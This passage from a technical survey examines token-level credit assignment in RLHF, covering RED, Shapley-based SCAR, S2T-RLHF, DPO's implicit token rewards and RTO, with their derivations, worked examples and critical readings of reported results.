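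Suppose the reward model scores unfinished text as if the response stopped there, and each token's reward is the change in score. "The Eiffel Tower opened in", a good beginning but a poor complete answer, might score −2. If the sentence scores 0.4 with the correct year and 0 with a wrong one, the correct year earns 2.4 and the wrong one earns 2. The difference of 0.4 is useful for training, but both rewards also include 2 points for finishing the sentence. The total is still right because earlier tokens lost those points by leaving the sentence unfinished. An accurate critic would cancel the effect, but an inaccurate one would leave noise or bias in the training signal.

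Zhang (2025) makes the same objection more generally in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, arguing that the reward model often scores partial responses inaccurately because they lie outside its training data. One remedy is to train the reward model on segments.

Despite this problem, RED raised the average test score in all six PPO comparisons on question answering and summarization that Li and colleagues report. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran ABC on two of them.

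| Task and model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Questions, Llama 3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 |

ABC scored below plain PPO in all four comparisons, which contradicts Chan and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't fully capture what drives the reward model's score.

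The reward model's scores are a biased measure of a policy trained on them, and gains were smaller or less consistent in other evaluations. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to questions with those of the supervised model that training started from. For LLaMA, RED raised the win rate from 33.5% to 59.5%. For Llama 3, it raised wins from 38% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. Wins and losses both rose for Qwen2.5 too. When GPT-4 compared RED directly with plain PPO on Llama 3, it preferred RED 41% of the time and plain PPO 29%. Twenty people also compared answers to ten questions each, and they chose RED's 42% of the time and plain PPO's 23.5%. Models with higher rewards had generally moved further from the reference model, so part of RED's gain may come from larger updates.

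Li and colleagues also tried to make responses both helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each aim. RED raised the share of safe responses in all four PPO comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. With a method that has no critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

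To test how accurate the token rewards need to be, Li and colleagues added random noise to them and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, RED still beat the terminal reward. This shows that RED tolerates random errors, which tend to cancel over many responses. A systematic error, such as a bonus for completing any sentence, would recur in every batch instead of canceling.

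Another test suggests that the results depend on details that don't change which policy is best. RED's token rewards add up to the original score minus the prompt's score. When Li and colleagues restored the original total by spreading the prompt's score evenly over the tokens, LLaMA's average on the question-answering test fell from 3.475 to 2.772. Plain PPO averaged 1.455, so the change removed more than a third of RED's gain.

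### Shapley values

RED measures what a token adds to the text before it, but a sentence's contribution may also depend on what comes after it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. It splits a response into $N$ segments and treats each one as a player. For any subset $S$ of the segments, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response when blanks replace the other segments. *SCAR* defines $v(\varnothing)$ as zero.

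Now add the segments one at a time in a random order. A segment's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score changes when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley values add up to the full score. Segments that contribute equally receive equal credit, and a segment that never changes the score receives none.

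Two segments have only two possible orders. Suppose an answer about the Eiffel Tower consists of a sentence with the wrong opening year and an accurate sentence about the World's Fair. The reward model scores the first sentence alone at −0.2, the second alone at 0.6, and both together at 0.3.

| Order of adding | Credit for the wrong year | Credit for the World's Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year, then World's Fair | −0.2 | 0.5 |
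| World's Fair, then wrong year | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.25 | 0.55 |

The two values add up to 0.3. The error gets negative credit even though the whole answer scored above zero, which is impossible under ABC. If the prompt alone scored zero, RED would divide the score as in the first row, because RED uses only the order in which the policy wrote the text.

In SCAR, Cao and colleagues assign each segment's value to its last token. In two of their three tasks, they also left 20% of the original score at the end of the response. Each response's total reward stays the same, and they use this to prove that the best policy does too. But a segment's credit depends on later segments, so SCAR, like ABC, can change the expected gradient.

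Dividing a score by Shapley values can encourage repetition. Suppose a sentence scores 0.6 and repeating it leaves the score unchanged. Each copy then has a Shapley value of 0.3, because either copy adds 0.6 if it is counted first and nothing if it is counted second. That may be a fair way to divide credit for the finished response, but the second copy added nothing when the policy wrote it. If an algorithm credits tokens only with later rewards, writing the second copy gets 0.3 and stopping gets 0. Repeating the sentence also lowers the first copy's reward from 0.6 to 0.3, but the algorithm doesn't count that loss against the decision to repeat, so it pushes the policy towards repetition. Training requires a measure of how much each choice changed the score when the policy made it.

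Exact Shapley values also require a score for every subset of segments, which is more than a million scores for a response with 20 segments. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of segments by using phrases for medium-length responses and sentences for long ones. They also approximate the Shapley value with the Owen value, which divides the segments into groups. It considers subsets within one group at a time and includes or excludes each other group as a whole. With 12 segments in three groups of four, this requires at most 192 scores instead of 4,096. If the groups follow a nested grammatical structure, the number of scores grows with the square of the number of segments.

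Assigning credit to short units still takes substantial compute. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with token-level credit and 7 with phrase-level credit. The learning curves were similar, though Cao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each. For the same GPU time, token-level credit reached lower rewards than ABC, while phrase-level credit reached higher rewards than any of the alternatives.

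They ran their main comparison on the same three kinds of task that Chan and colleagues used, with five random seeds. The table shows average test scores after training.

| Task | Terminal reward | Uniform smoothing | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

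SCAR has the highest score in every row. Automatic judges also preferred its summaries to ABC's 60.3% of the time and its dialogue responses 54.9% of the time. Against the terminal reward, the figures were 61.2% and 56.3%.

Results conflict on whether uniform smoothing works better than the terminal reward. Chan and colleagues found that it was worse on film reviews and better in dialogue. Cao and colleagues found the reverse on both tasks, although they used Chan and colleagues' code. One table reports averages during training and the other reports final test scores, which may explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the earlier summarization results and switched to other code for that task. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on details of the training set-up. The texts were also short, with 16 to 24 new tokens for film reviews and 53 for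 summaries, so these two tasks provide little evidence about credit assignment in long responses.

SCAR also has to score unfinished text, and its text with blanks may be even less like the reward model's training data than RED's openings are. Cao and colleagues write that $v(S)$ should ideally be the expected score when the policy fills in the missing parts, and they call blanks a practical approximation. They list as a limitation that the method assumes the reward model can score partial text. That assumption is particularly doubtful for rewards based only on a final answer, because removing the answer would remove the whole reward.

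### Sentences first, then tokens

Smaller changes to a response keep it closer to the text the reward model was trained on. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) delete one word at a time and score the otherwise complete response. They argue that people judge responses by sentences, so dividing a noisy score directly among tokens can amplify the noise. Their method first divides credit among the sentences and then among the tokens within each one.

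One method deletes up to three words from each sentence, one at a time, and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) change each time. A regression on these changes gives an influence vector $g_i$, which estimates how changes in the sentence's meaning affect the score. A ten-sentence response needs at most 30 extra scores, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values over the same sentences.

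The vectors then enter a calculation inspired by Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties divide a joint gain. With $M_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j$, the method looks for positive numbers $b_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, b_j = \frac{1}{b_i},$$

and gives sentence $i$ the share $u_i / \sum_j u_j$. If the influence vectors are at right angles, the solution is simple: $u_i$ is the length of $g_i$. Two sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 receive 75% and 25% of the credit.

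The length of a vector doesn't reveal whether the sentence helped or harmed the response. Reversing the first vector, so that a helpful sentence becomes an equally harmful one, would leave its share at 75%. The next stage does not correct this. A small network gives every token a positive weight within its sentence. Multiplying this by the sentence's share gives a token weight $w_t$, and training uses the advantage

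$$A_t = A\left[(1-\mu) + \mu\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right],$$

where $A$ is the response's score minus a baseline, $\bar w$ is the average weight, and clipping limits extreme values. All the weights are positive, so every token's advantage has the same sign. In a good answer with one influential error, training reinforces the error more strongly than the less influential correct sentences. Subtracting a baseline does at least remove ABC's dependence on the arbitrary zero of the reward scale.

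The token weights are less closely tied to the reward model. The network that produces them learns alongside the policy, and its objective doesn't require the weights to reflect which words affected the score. Under the simplified loss that Chen and colleagues give, the network can do better on a good response by moving weight onto tokens that already have high probability under the policy.

Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its responses won about 53% of comparisons with the terminal-reward model's and lost about 36.5%, with the rest ties. They won 51.5% and lost 38% against ABC, and won about 48% and lost about 43% against SCAR. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the same pairs, the lead over SCAR shrank to about 46% to 44%.

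They present stability as the main benefit. With their method, the training objective changed by an average of 0.001 between recorded steps over the first 1,000 training steps, compared with 0.011 with the terminal reward. But the spreads, 0.013 and 0.034, are much larger than the corresponding averages, and the study used only three seeds. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the averages were closer, at 0.007 and 0.011.

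The evidence that sentences are the right unit is mixed too. When Chen and colleagues used more aggressive training settings, token-level credit alone was less stable early on. But when GPT-4o mini was the judge, the full method beat its sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and its token-only version by only about 49% to 42%. With the reward model as judge, the lead was larger over the token-only version instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sentences may be poor units for mathematical proofs and code, and that dividing a mistaken score can't correct it.

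### Do the credits match the words that mattered?

Each method uses different evidence about what produced the reward model's score, which affects how much computation the method needs and what kinds of credit it can assign.

| Method | Evidence for a token's credit | Scoring passes per response | Mixed signs in one response | Depends on later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform smoothing | None | 1 | No | Yes |
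| ABC | Attention at the last position | 1 | No | Yes |
| RED | Change in the running score | 1 | Yes | No |
| SCAR | Scores with segments blanked out | Many; grows with the square of the number of segments | Yes | Yes |
| S2T-RLHF | Scores after one-word deletions, then learned weights | 1, plus up to 3 per sentence | No | Yes |

ABC's assumption that heavily attended tokens matter most to the score is the most questionable. Cao and colleagues point out that much of a transformer's processing happens before the last layer. By that layer, the representation of a late token can contain information from the whole response, so heavy attention to a full stop doesn't mean that the full stop mattered. In their example, the policy completes a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising "a deeply powerful and moving story". ABC gives a large share of the 10-point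 score to the final full stop and almost nothing to the important earlier words. SCAR gives 4.0 to "moving" and 2.2 to "powerful", and some of the early words receive negative credit.

One well-chosen sentence doesn't show how often this happens. Li and colleagues also showed 20 people ten responses each, with RED's token rewards, and asked whether the rewards for the most important words were reasonable. They said yes in 97% of cases. But the participants saw the rewards before giving an opinion, could answer only "reasonable" or "not reasonable", and saw no alternative division. They might also have accepted ABC's credits, or rewards shuffled at random among the content words.

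A better test would have people mark the decisive words before seeing any rewards, then compare their choices with the rewards that several methods assign. A mismatch could still mean either that the method misidentified what determined the reward model's score, or that the score depended on something people don't value, such as the response's length. Deleting words and checking the change in score tests only whether a method correctly identifies what affects the score, while human markings also test whether those things should affect it.

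## Does a model trained by direct preference optimization contain token rewards?

The methods for dividing a score all start from a reward model, but direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use one. Rafailov and colleagues derive a reward for each token from its log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference model. If they are right, training a model with DPO also produces a dense reward, with no further training. Other researchers have since used these log-ratios as rewards in PPO and as scores for reasoning steps.

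### The DPO loss

For any reward $r$, the policy with the highest expected score after the KL penalty has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

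The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so this term cancels, and the policy's own log-ratios can replace the reward model's scores. Let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For pairs of a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$, DPO minimises

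$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y^w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y^l)\big)\Big].$$ An ordinary reward model minimises the same loss with a different formula for the score.

Small changes to the probabilities of many tokens are enough to fit a comparison. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score difference of 1 requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Spread over 200 tokens, that is growth of about 5% per token.

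### From responses to tokens

The derivation above treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it with each token as an action. Let $r_t$ be the reward for token $y_t$ before any KL penalty, and let $V^*(s_t)$ be the expected return, including KL penalties, when the best policy continues from $s_t$. A finished response has $V^* = 0$.

The Bellman equation splits the value of writing a token into what it earns now and what can follow:

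$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r_t + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The middle term is the part of the KL penalty that depends on the reference model. The other part rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, and with it the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm gives $\beta \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t)$. Substituting the Bellman equation and moving the reference term to the left produces the main result:

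$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is a shaped reward with $V^*$ as the potential. A token's log-ratio is its own reward plus the change it makes to $V^*$, which measures how well the response is likely to turn out. If people judge only finished responses, every token before the last has $r_t = 0$, so its log-ratio is just the change in $V^*$.

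When the log-ratios are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_1)$, the value of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so it cancels when they are compared, and the result is the same DPO loss. DPO training therefore also fits token rewards, at least in principle.

In the two-token example, AA scores 1 and every other sequence scores 0. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that picks A and B equally often, the prompt has value $\log\frac{e+3}{4} = 0.357$. The value rises to $\log\frac{e+1}{2} = 0.620$ if the first token is A and falls to 0 if it is B.

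| Response | Score | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 |
| AB | 0 | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| BA | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| BB | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

The best policy's probabilities give the same numbers. The policy opens with A 65.0% of the time instead of 50%, so the reward for the first A is $\log(0.650/0.5)$, or 0.263. The two token rewards for AA add up to $1 - 0.357$, but AA still scores exactly 1 more than each of the other responses.

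Without a KL penalty, the starting policy's advantages for the two tokens of AA were 0.25 and 0.5. The new numbers differ because $V^*$ is computed with the best policy writing the remaining tokens. A very large $\beta$ keeps that policy close to the reference model, and the log-ratios approach 0.25 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy almost always writes AA, so each A gets 0.069 and a B after an opening A gets −0.931.

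This asymmetry affects how to read any display of DPO's token rewards. No probability exceeds 1, so a token's reward cannot exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a token to which the reference model gave a probability of 90% can receive at most about 0.01, however important it is. The correct opening year of the Eiffel Tower may receive almost no reward if the reference model already gave it a high probability, but a wrong year in the same place can still receive a large penalty.

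### What comparisons cannot settle

In the example, suppose one annotator awards 1 point for the second A in AA and nothing for any other token. Another awards 0.6 for an opening A, then adds 0.4 if the next token is A or subtracts 0.6 if it is B. Both give AA a total of 1 and every other response 0, so they would make the same choices in every comparison of complete responses.

The same is true whenever two sets of token rewards differ by a potential that is zero for finished responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for every reward function in the Bradley–Terry model, some policy's log-ratios imply the same preferences and the same best policy. An exact DPO solution gives 0.263 and 0.380 for both annotators. Those numbers are useful for training, but we can't tell from them which words each annotator liked.

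The existence of token rewards is also weak evidence, because Rafailov and colleagues show that every language model is the best policy for some token reward. Even a model trained on randomly shuffled preferences would have log-ratios, so for a model trained on real preferences, the accuracy of the log-ratios matters more than their existence.

The equation guarantees accuracy only at the exact optimum. Suppose the training data compare AA with BB but never with AB. A network can fit these comparisons perfectly by giving A a 73.1% probability as the first token and keeping A and B equally likely as the second. The log-ratios are then 0.380 and 0 for AA and −0.620 and 0 for BB, so the totals differ by exactly 1. But the second A gets no credit, and the network rates AB as highly as AA. A comparison between AA and AB would reveal the mistake, because the first token's log-ratio cancels and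 the preference can only come from the second token.

The DPO gradient does little to separate good tokens from bad ones within a response. It raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and lowers that of every token in the rejected response, using the same multiplier for each token. If the preferred answer contains a wrong year, training makes the wrong year more likely. The network can learn that the year is an error only from other comparisons in which similar errors appear in the rejected response.

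The sign of a log-ratio also doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones. The average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the reference model equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so this average is negative whenever the two models differ. For the first token of the example, the average of +0.263 and −0.357 is −0.047. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable. When they fine-tuned a model on summaries and then applied DPO, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell, but the gap between them grew.

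### Do the log-ratios find mistakes?

To test for credit assignment, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The correct summary of one post, about a job interview, mentioned an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed this to 250,000 for a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both false statements stood out, and the colours stayed about the same elsewhere, even after the first error.

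Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. DPO might also have produced it just by making the policy more confident. The false salary was improbable given the post, and a more confident policy would give improbable tokens low log-ratios whether or not people object to them. Comparing false words with equally surprising true words would distinguish the two explanations.

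Similar pictures from other models are less encouraging. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that asks for five numbers in descending order. DPO gave lower rewards to a few wrong tokens, such as "13", but nearly uniform rewards to the rest. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a school maths problem on which DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in both the right and the wrong answer, and little weight to the dollar amounts that decided the result.

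The flat rewards may not be a failure, because predictable tokens can't receive much reward. The rewards on line breaks are harder to justify, since line breaks appear in both answers. But each picture shows a hand-picked example, and the models and training data differ, so the pictures are not enough to estimate how often DPO assigns credit correctly.

Rafailov and colleagues also ran a quantitative test. Their equations imply that, over any number of tokens, the rewards plus the reference terms plus the value of the resulting state add up to

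$$V^*(s_1) + \beta \sum_t \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The first term depends only on the prompt, so searching for the most probable text under the best policy also means searching for the highest reward, with the reference terms included. Beam search is a simple way to do this. It keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of one.

Beam search with five beams raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 points, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a sign of over-optimising a learned reward.

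Both results fit the theory but test it only indirectly. Beam search can improve text from models with no preference training. It also ranks partial responses by total probability, so it could work well even if the log-ratios assign credit to the wrong tokens.

### Dependence on exact wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence. It compares DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio, with an ordinary reward model that computes a score from its internal representation of the response. Both kinds were trained from the same language models with the same data and loss. The table shows how often each ranked a pair of unseen responses correctly, averaged over six language models.

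| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues reject one suggested reason for the gap, that the implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but couldn't produce any. To identify correct routes, it only has to raise their probability relative to the reference model,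 and that probability can grow many times over and still be too small for the model to generate one.

Razin and colleagues' own explanation starts from the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If training makes "excellent" more likely at some point in a response, other words become less likely there, and the probability of "superb" may fall as much as that of "terrible". An ordinary reward model can raise its scores for both positive words together because it represents them similarly. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, they prove that the implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance.

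In practice, the implicit reward can do far worse than chance. In one experiment, models were trained to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. The implicit reward and an ordinary reward model were both always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Training on some wordings of agreement had lowered the implicit reward for other wordings below that for disagreement.

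Razin and colleagues scored only whole responses. But the implicit score is the sum of the token log-ratios, so its dependence on wording must come from them. A policy trained on these log-ratios could lose reward for using a good word just because the preferred responses in the data happened to use a different one. The chat-trained models' better results on maths and code show that this weakness does not dominate in every domain, but Razin and colleagues do not explain this exception.

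### More informative pairs

If long responses differ in too many ways, one remedy is to reduce the number of differences. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to correct each rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide and changing only what was wrong. They then used the corrected version as the preferred response in the pair. They also gave extra weight in the DPO loss to the tokens that differed, particularly those with low probability under the policy.

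Their tests separate the effects of the two changes. The first two columns show average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the last shows the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Token weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Corrected pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
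| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

The corrected pairs helped more than the weights in every column. The AA and AB example would suggest this, although the corrections also bring in knowledge from another model. On unseen comparisons, the combined method ranked 73.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.2% for DPO.

Jiang and colleagues also show that their model gives larger rewards to important phrases, such as "descending order" in the number problem. This is weaker evidence, because the loss gives extra weight to tokens that differ between the two responses, which partly explains the larger log-ratios on those tokens.

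### Weights that change during training

Another approach uses the model's own log-ratios to weight tokens during training. In *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), a small network computes each token's weight from the size of its log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. Uncertainty is included because the log-ratios fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next at tokens where the reference model was uncertain. The weights average 1 within each response and are updated throughout training.

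Zhao and colleagues motivate this by tracking log-ratios during an ordinary DPO run. They compared the 20% of tokens with the largest log-ratios early in training with the top 20% at the end and found an overlap of 56%, against 20% expected by chance. They infer that the rewards for line breaks reflect an early stage of training, not a permanent flaw. But their main evidence is that the ranking of tokens gradually approaches the final ranking, which would happen in any run that converges, whether or not the final ranking is correct.

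With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Se-DPO achieved a win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an automatic judge, the win rate rose from 36.2% to 43.3%. Responses also became about 20% longer, but the advantage on AlpacaEval 2 remained after adjusting for length. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers to questions in several subjects, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a related run, the grades were above 9 for writing and the humanities but below 5 for reasoning, coding and maths, where a single wrong token can ruin an answer.

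Weights frozen after about 4% of training gave almost no benefit, with 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for updating the weights. But the policy had barely moved from the reference model by that point, so the test does not show how well log-ratios from a finished DPO model would work.

The weights also stop the intermediate values in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation from canceling, because one token's change in prospects may count double and the next token's half. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their objective as an approximation.

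Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, use the same log-ratios in nearly the opposite way. They treat unusually high log-ratios in a rejected response as signs of risk and penalise those tokens further. Under Rafailov and colleagues' interpretation, such tokens may be the best part of the response, such as the correct sentence in an answer that fails for another reason. Ji and Wan report better results than DPO on chat, safety and maths, but these results don't show which interpretation is right for individual tokens.

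### Preferences at every position

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model directly to tokens. It pairs each token in the preferred response with the token at the same position in the rejected one, and assumes that the difference between the two tokens' values determines which is preferable.

The two tokens usually follow different text, so a comparison at position 50 leaves the values of two different 49-token openings. If the preferred response already had the better opening, its next token would get credit for that too. DPO avoids this problem because it adds up the log-ratios over the whole response, which leaves only the value of the shared prompt. One version of the token-level method trains a small addition to the network to estimate and remove the difference in value between the openings. Another compares advantages instead of values, which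 leaves a different correction to estimate.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the best choice at every position if their model of token preferences is correct. They report better and more varied responses than DPO and earlier token-level methods on instruction following, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summarization. But people still compared only whole responses. The token preferences come from assuming that each verdict applies at every position, not from new information about what people liked, so a wrong year in the preferred answer counts as evidence for that year.

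### A separate model for token scores

Chen and colleagues blame DPO's poor credit on using one network both to write text and to score it, since a probable token is not necessarily a good one. Their alternative, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), is a separate model that gives each token a score $Z(s_t, y_t)$. They train it on the same kind of comparisons by fitting

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta(\bar Z^w - \bar Z^l) - \gamma\big),$$

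where $\bar Z$ is the average token score in a response and $\gamma$ is a constant. The scores then serve as estimates of $Q^*$ during reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues reach this simple formula by assuming that the best policy is almost deterministic, which lets them drop the term that would turn the scores into probabilities. In DPO, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 selects one set of token rewards from the many that imply the same preferences. Q-RM has no such requirement, so adding a potential that is zero at both the prompt and the finished response can move credit between tokens without changing the loss. Its token scores therefore depend on the starting model and on how the network generalises, as well as on the comparisons.

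The scores nevertheless worked well in training. Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on two sets of maths problems, using rewards from 70-billion-parameter models. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO.

| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7 | 48.6 |
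| DPO log-ratios | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The PPO comparison is biased towards Q-RM, because Chen and colleagues set PPO's discount to 0.9 per token. A reward 50 tokens away therefore counts for only 0.5% of its value. This severely handicaps a single reward at the end of a response, whereas Q-RM's scores enter the advantage undiscounted. The same problem weakens their finding that PPO with Q-RM needed about one-twelfth as many samples as PPO with one score per response. They mention no such discount for REINFORCE, where Q-RM led by a similar margin. On AlpacaEval 2, Q-RM beat DPO's log-ratios with both algorithms, but another token-level reward did slightly better than Q-RM with PPO.

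Q-RM ranked whole answers to the easier set of maths problems less accurately than both alternatives, but training with it produced the best policy. A model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor source of token rewards. Training a policy on the log-ratios is therefore a more informative test than checking how well they rank responses.

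## Do rewards taken from a preference-trained model improve reinforcement learning?

Zhong and colleagues trained policies on DPO's log-ratios using Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which is ordinary PPO with a different reward. In their experiments, RTO produced better chat models than PPO with a terminal reward. Their ablations suggest that the log-ratios helped mainly by providing reward early in the response, and much less by changing which responses scored best.

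### The algorithm

RTO starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference model. The trainers apply DPO to one copy of it, which gives a preference-trained model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, and fit a small reward model to the same comparisons. PPO then trains another copy as the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the DPO model and the reference model compute the probability of each token in it, and token $t$ receives

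$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta_3\, r(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[t = T].$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ scales the DPO reward, $\beta_2$ is the usual KL coefficient, and $\beta_3$ scales the reward model's score, which is given only at the last token. Multiplying all three by the same number would leave the best policy unchanged, so Zhong and colleagues fix $\beta_3$ at 1. Their main experiment uses $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and $\beta_2 = 0.01$. While the policy still equals the reference model, a token with probability 0.3 under the reference model and 0.6 under the DPO model receives a reward of $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035.

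Zhong and colleagues keep the final score because it helps to prevent extremely long or short responses. A reward model with 1 billion parameters is enough for this purpose. The critic starts from the same small model, and they estimate that this saves enough computing resources to make up for running the extra models.

### Results

The main experiment starts from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and uses UltraFeedback, a large set of compared responses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

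| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |

RTO leads PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, but the two runs differ in more than the density of the reward. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and initialized its critic from it, while RTO used the 1-billion-parameter model for both, and the learning rates also differed. A smaller reward model would normally hurt performance, so it is unlikely to explain the gain, but Zhong and colleagues report no run of plain PPO with the small model to confirm this. SimPO, which uses no reinforcement learning, comes within 1.5 points of RTO on AlpacaEval 2 but falls well behind on Arena-Hard.

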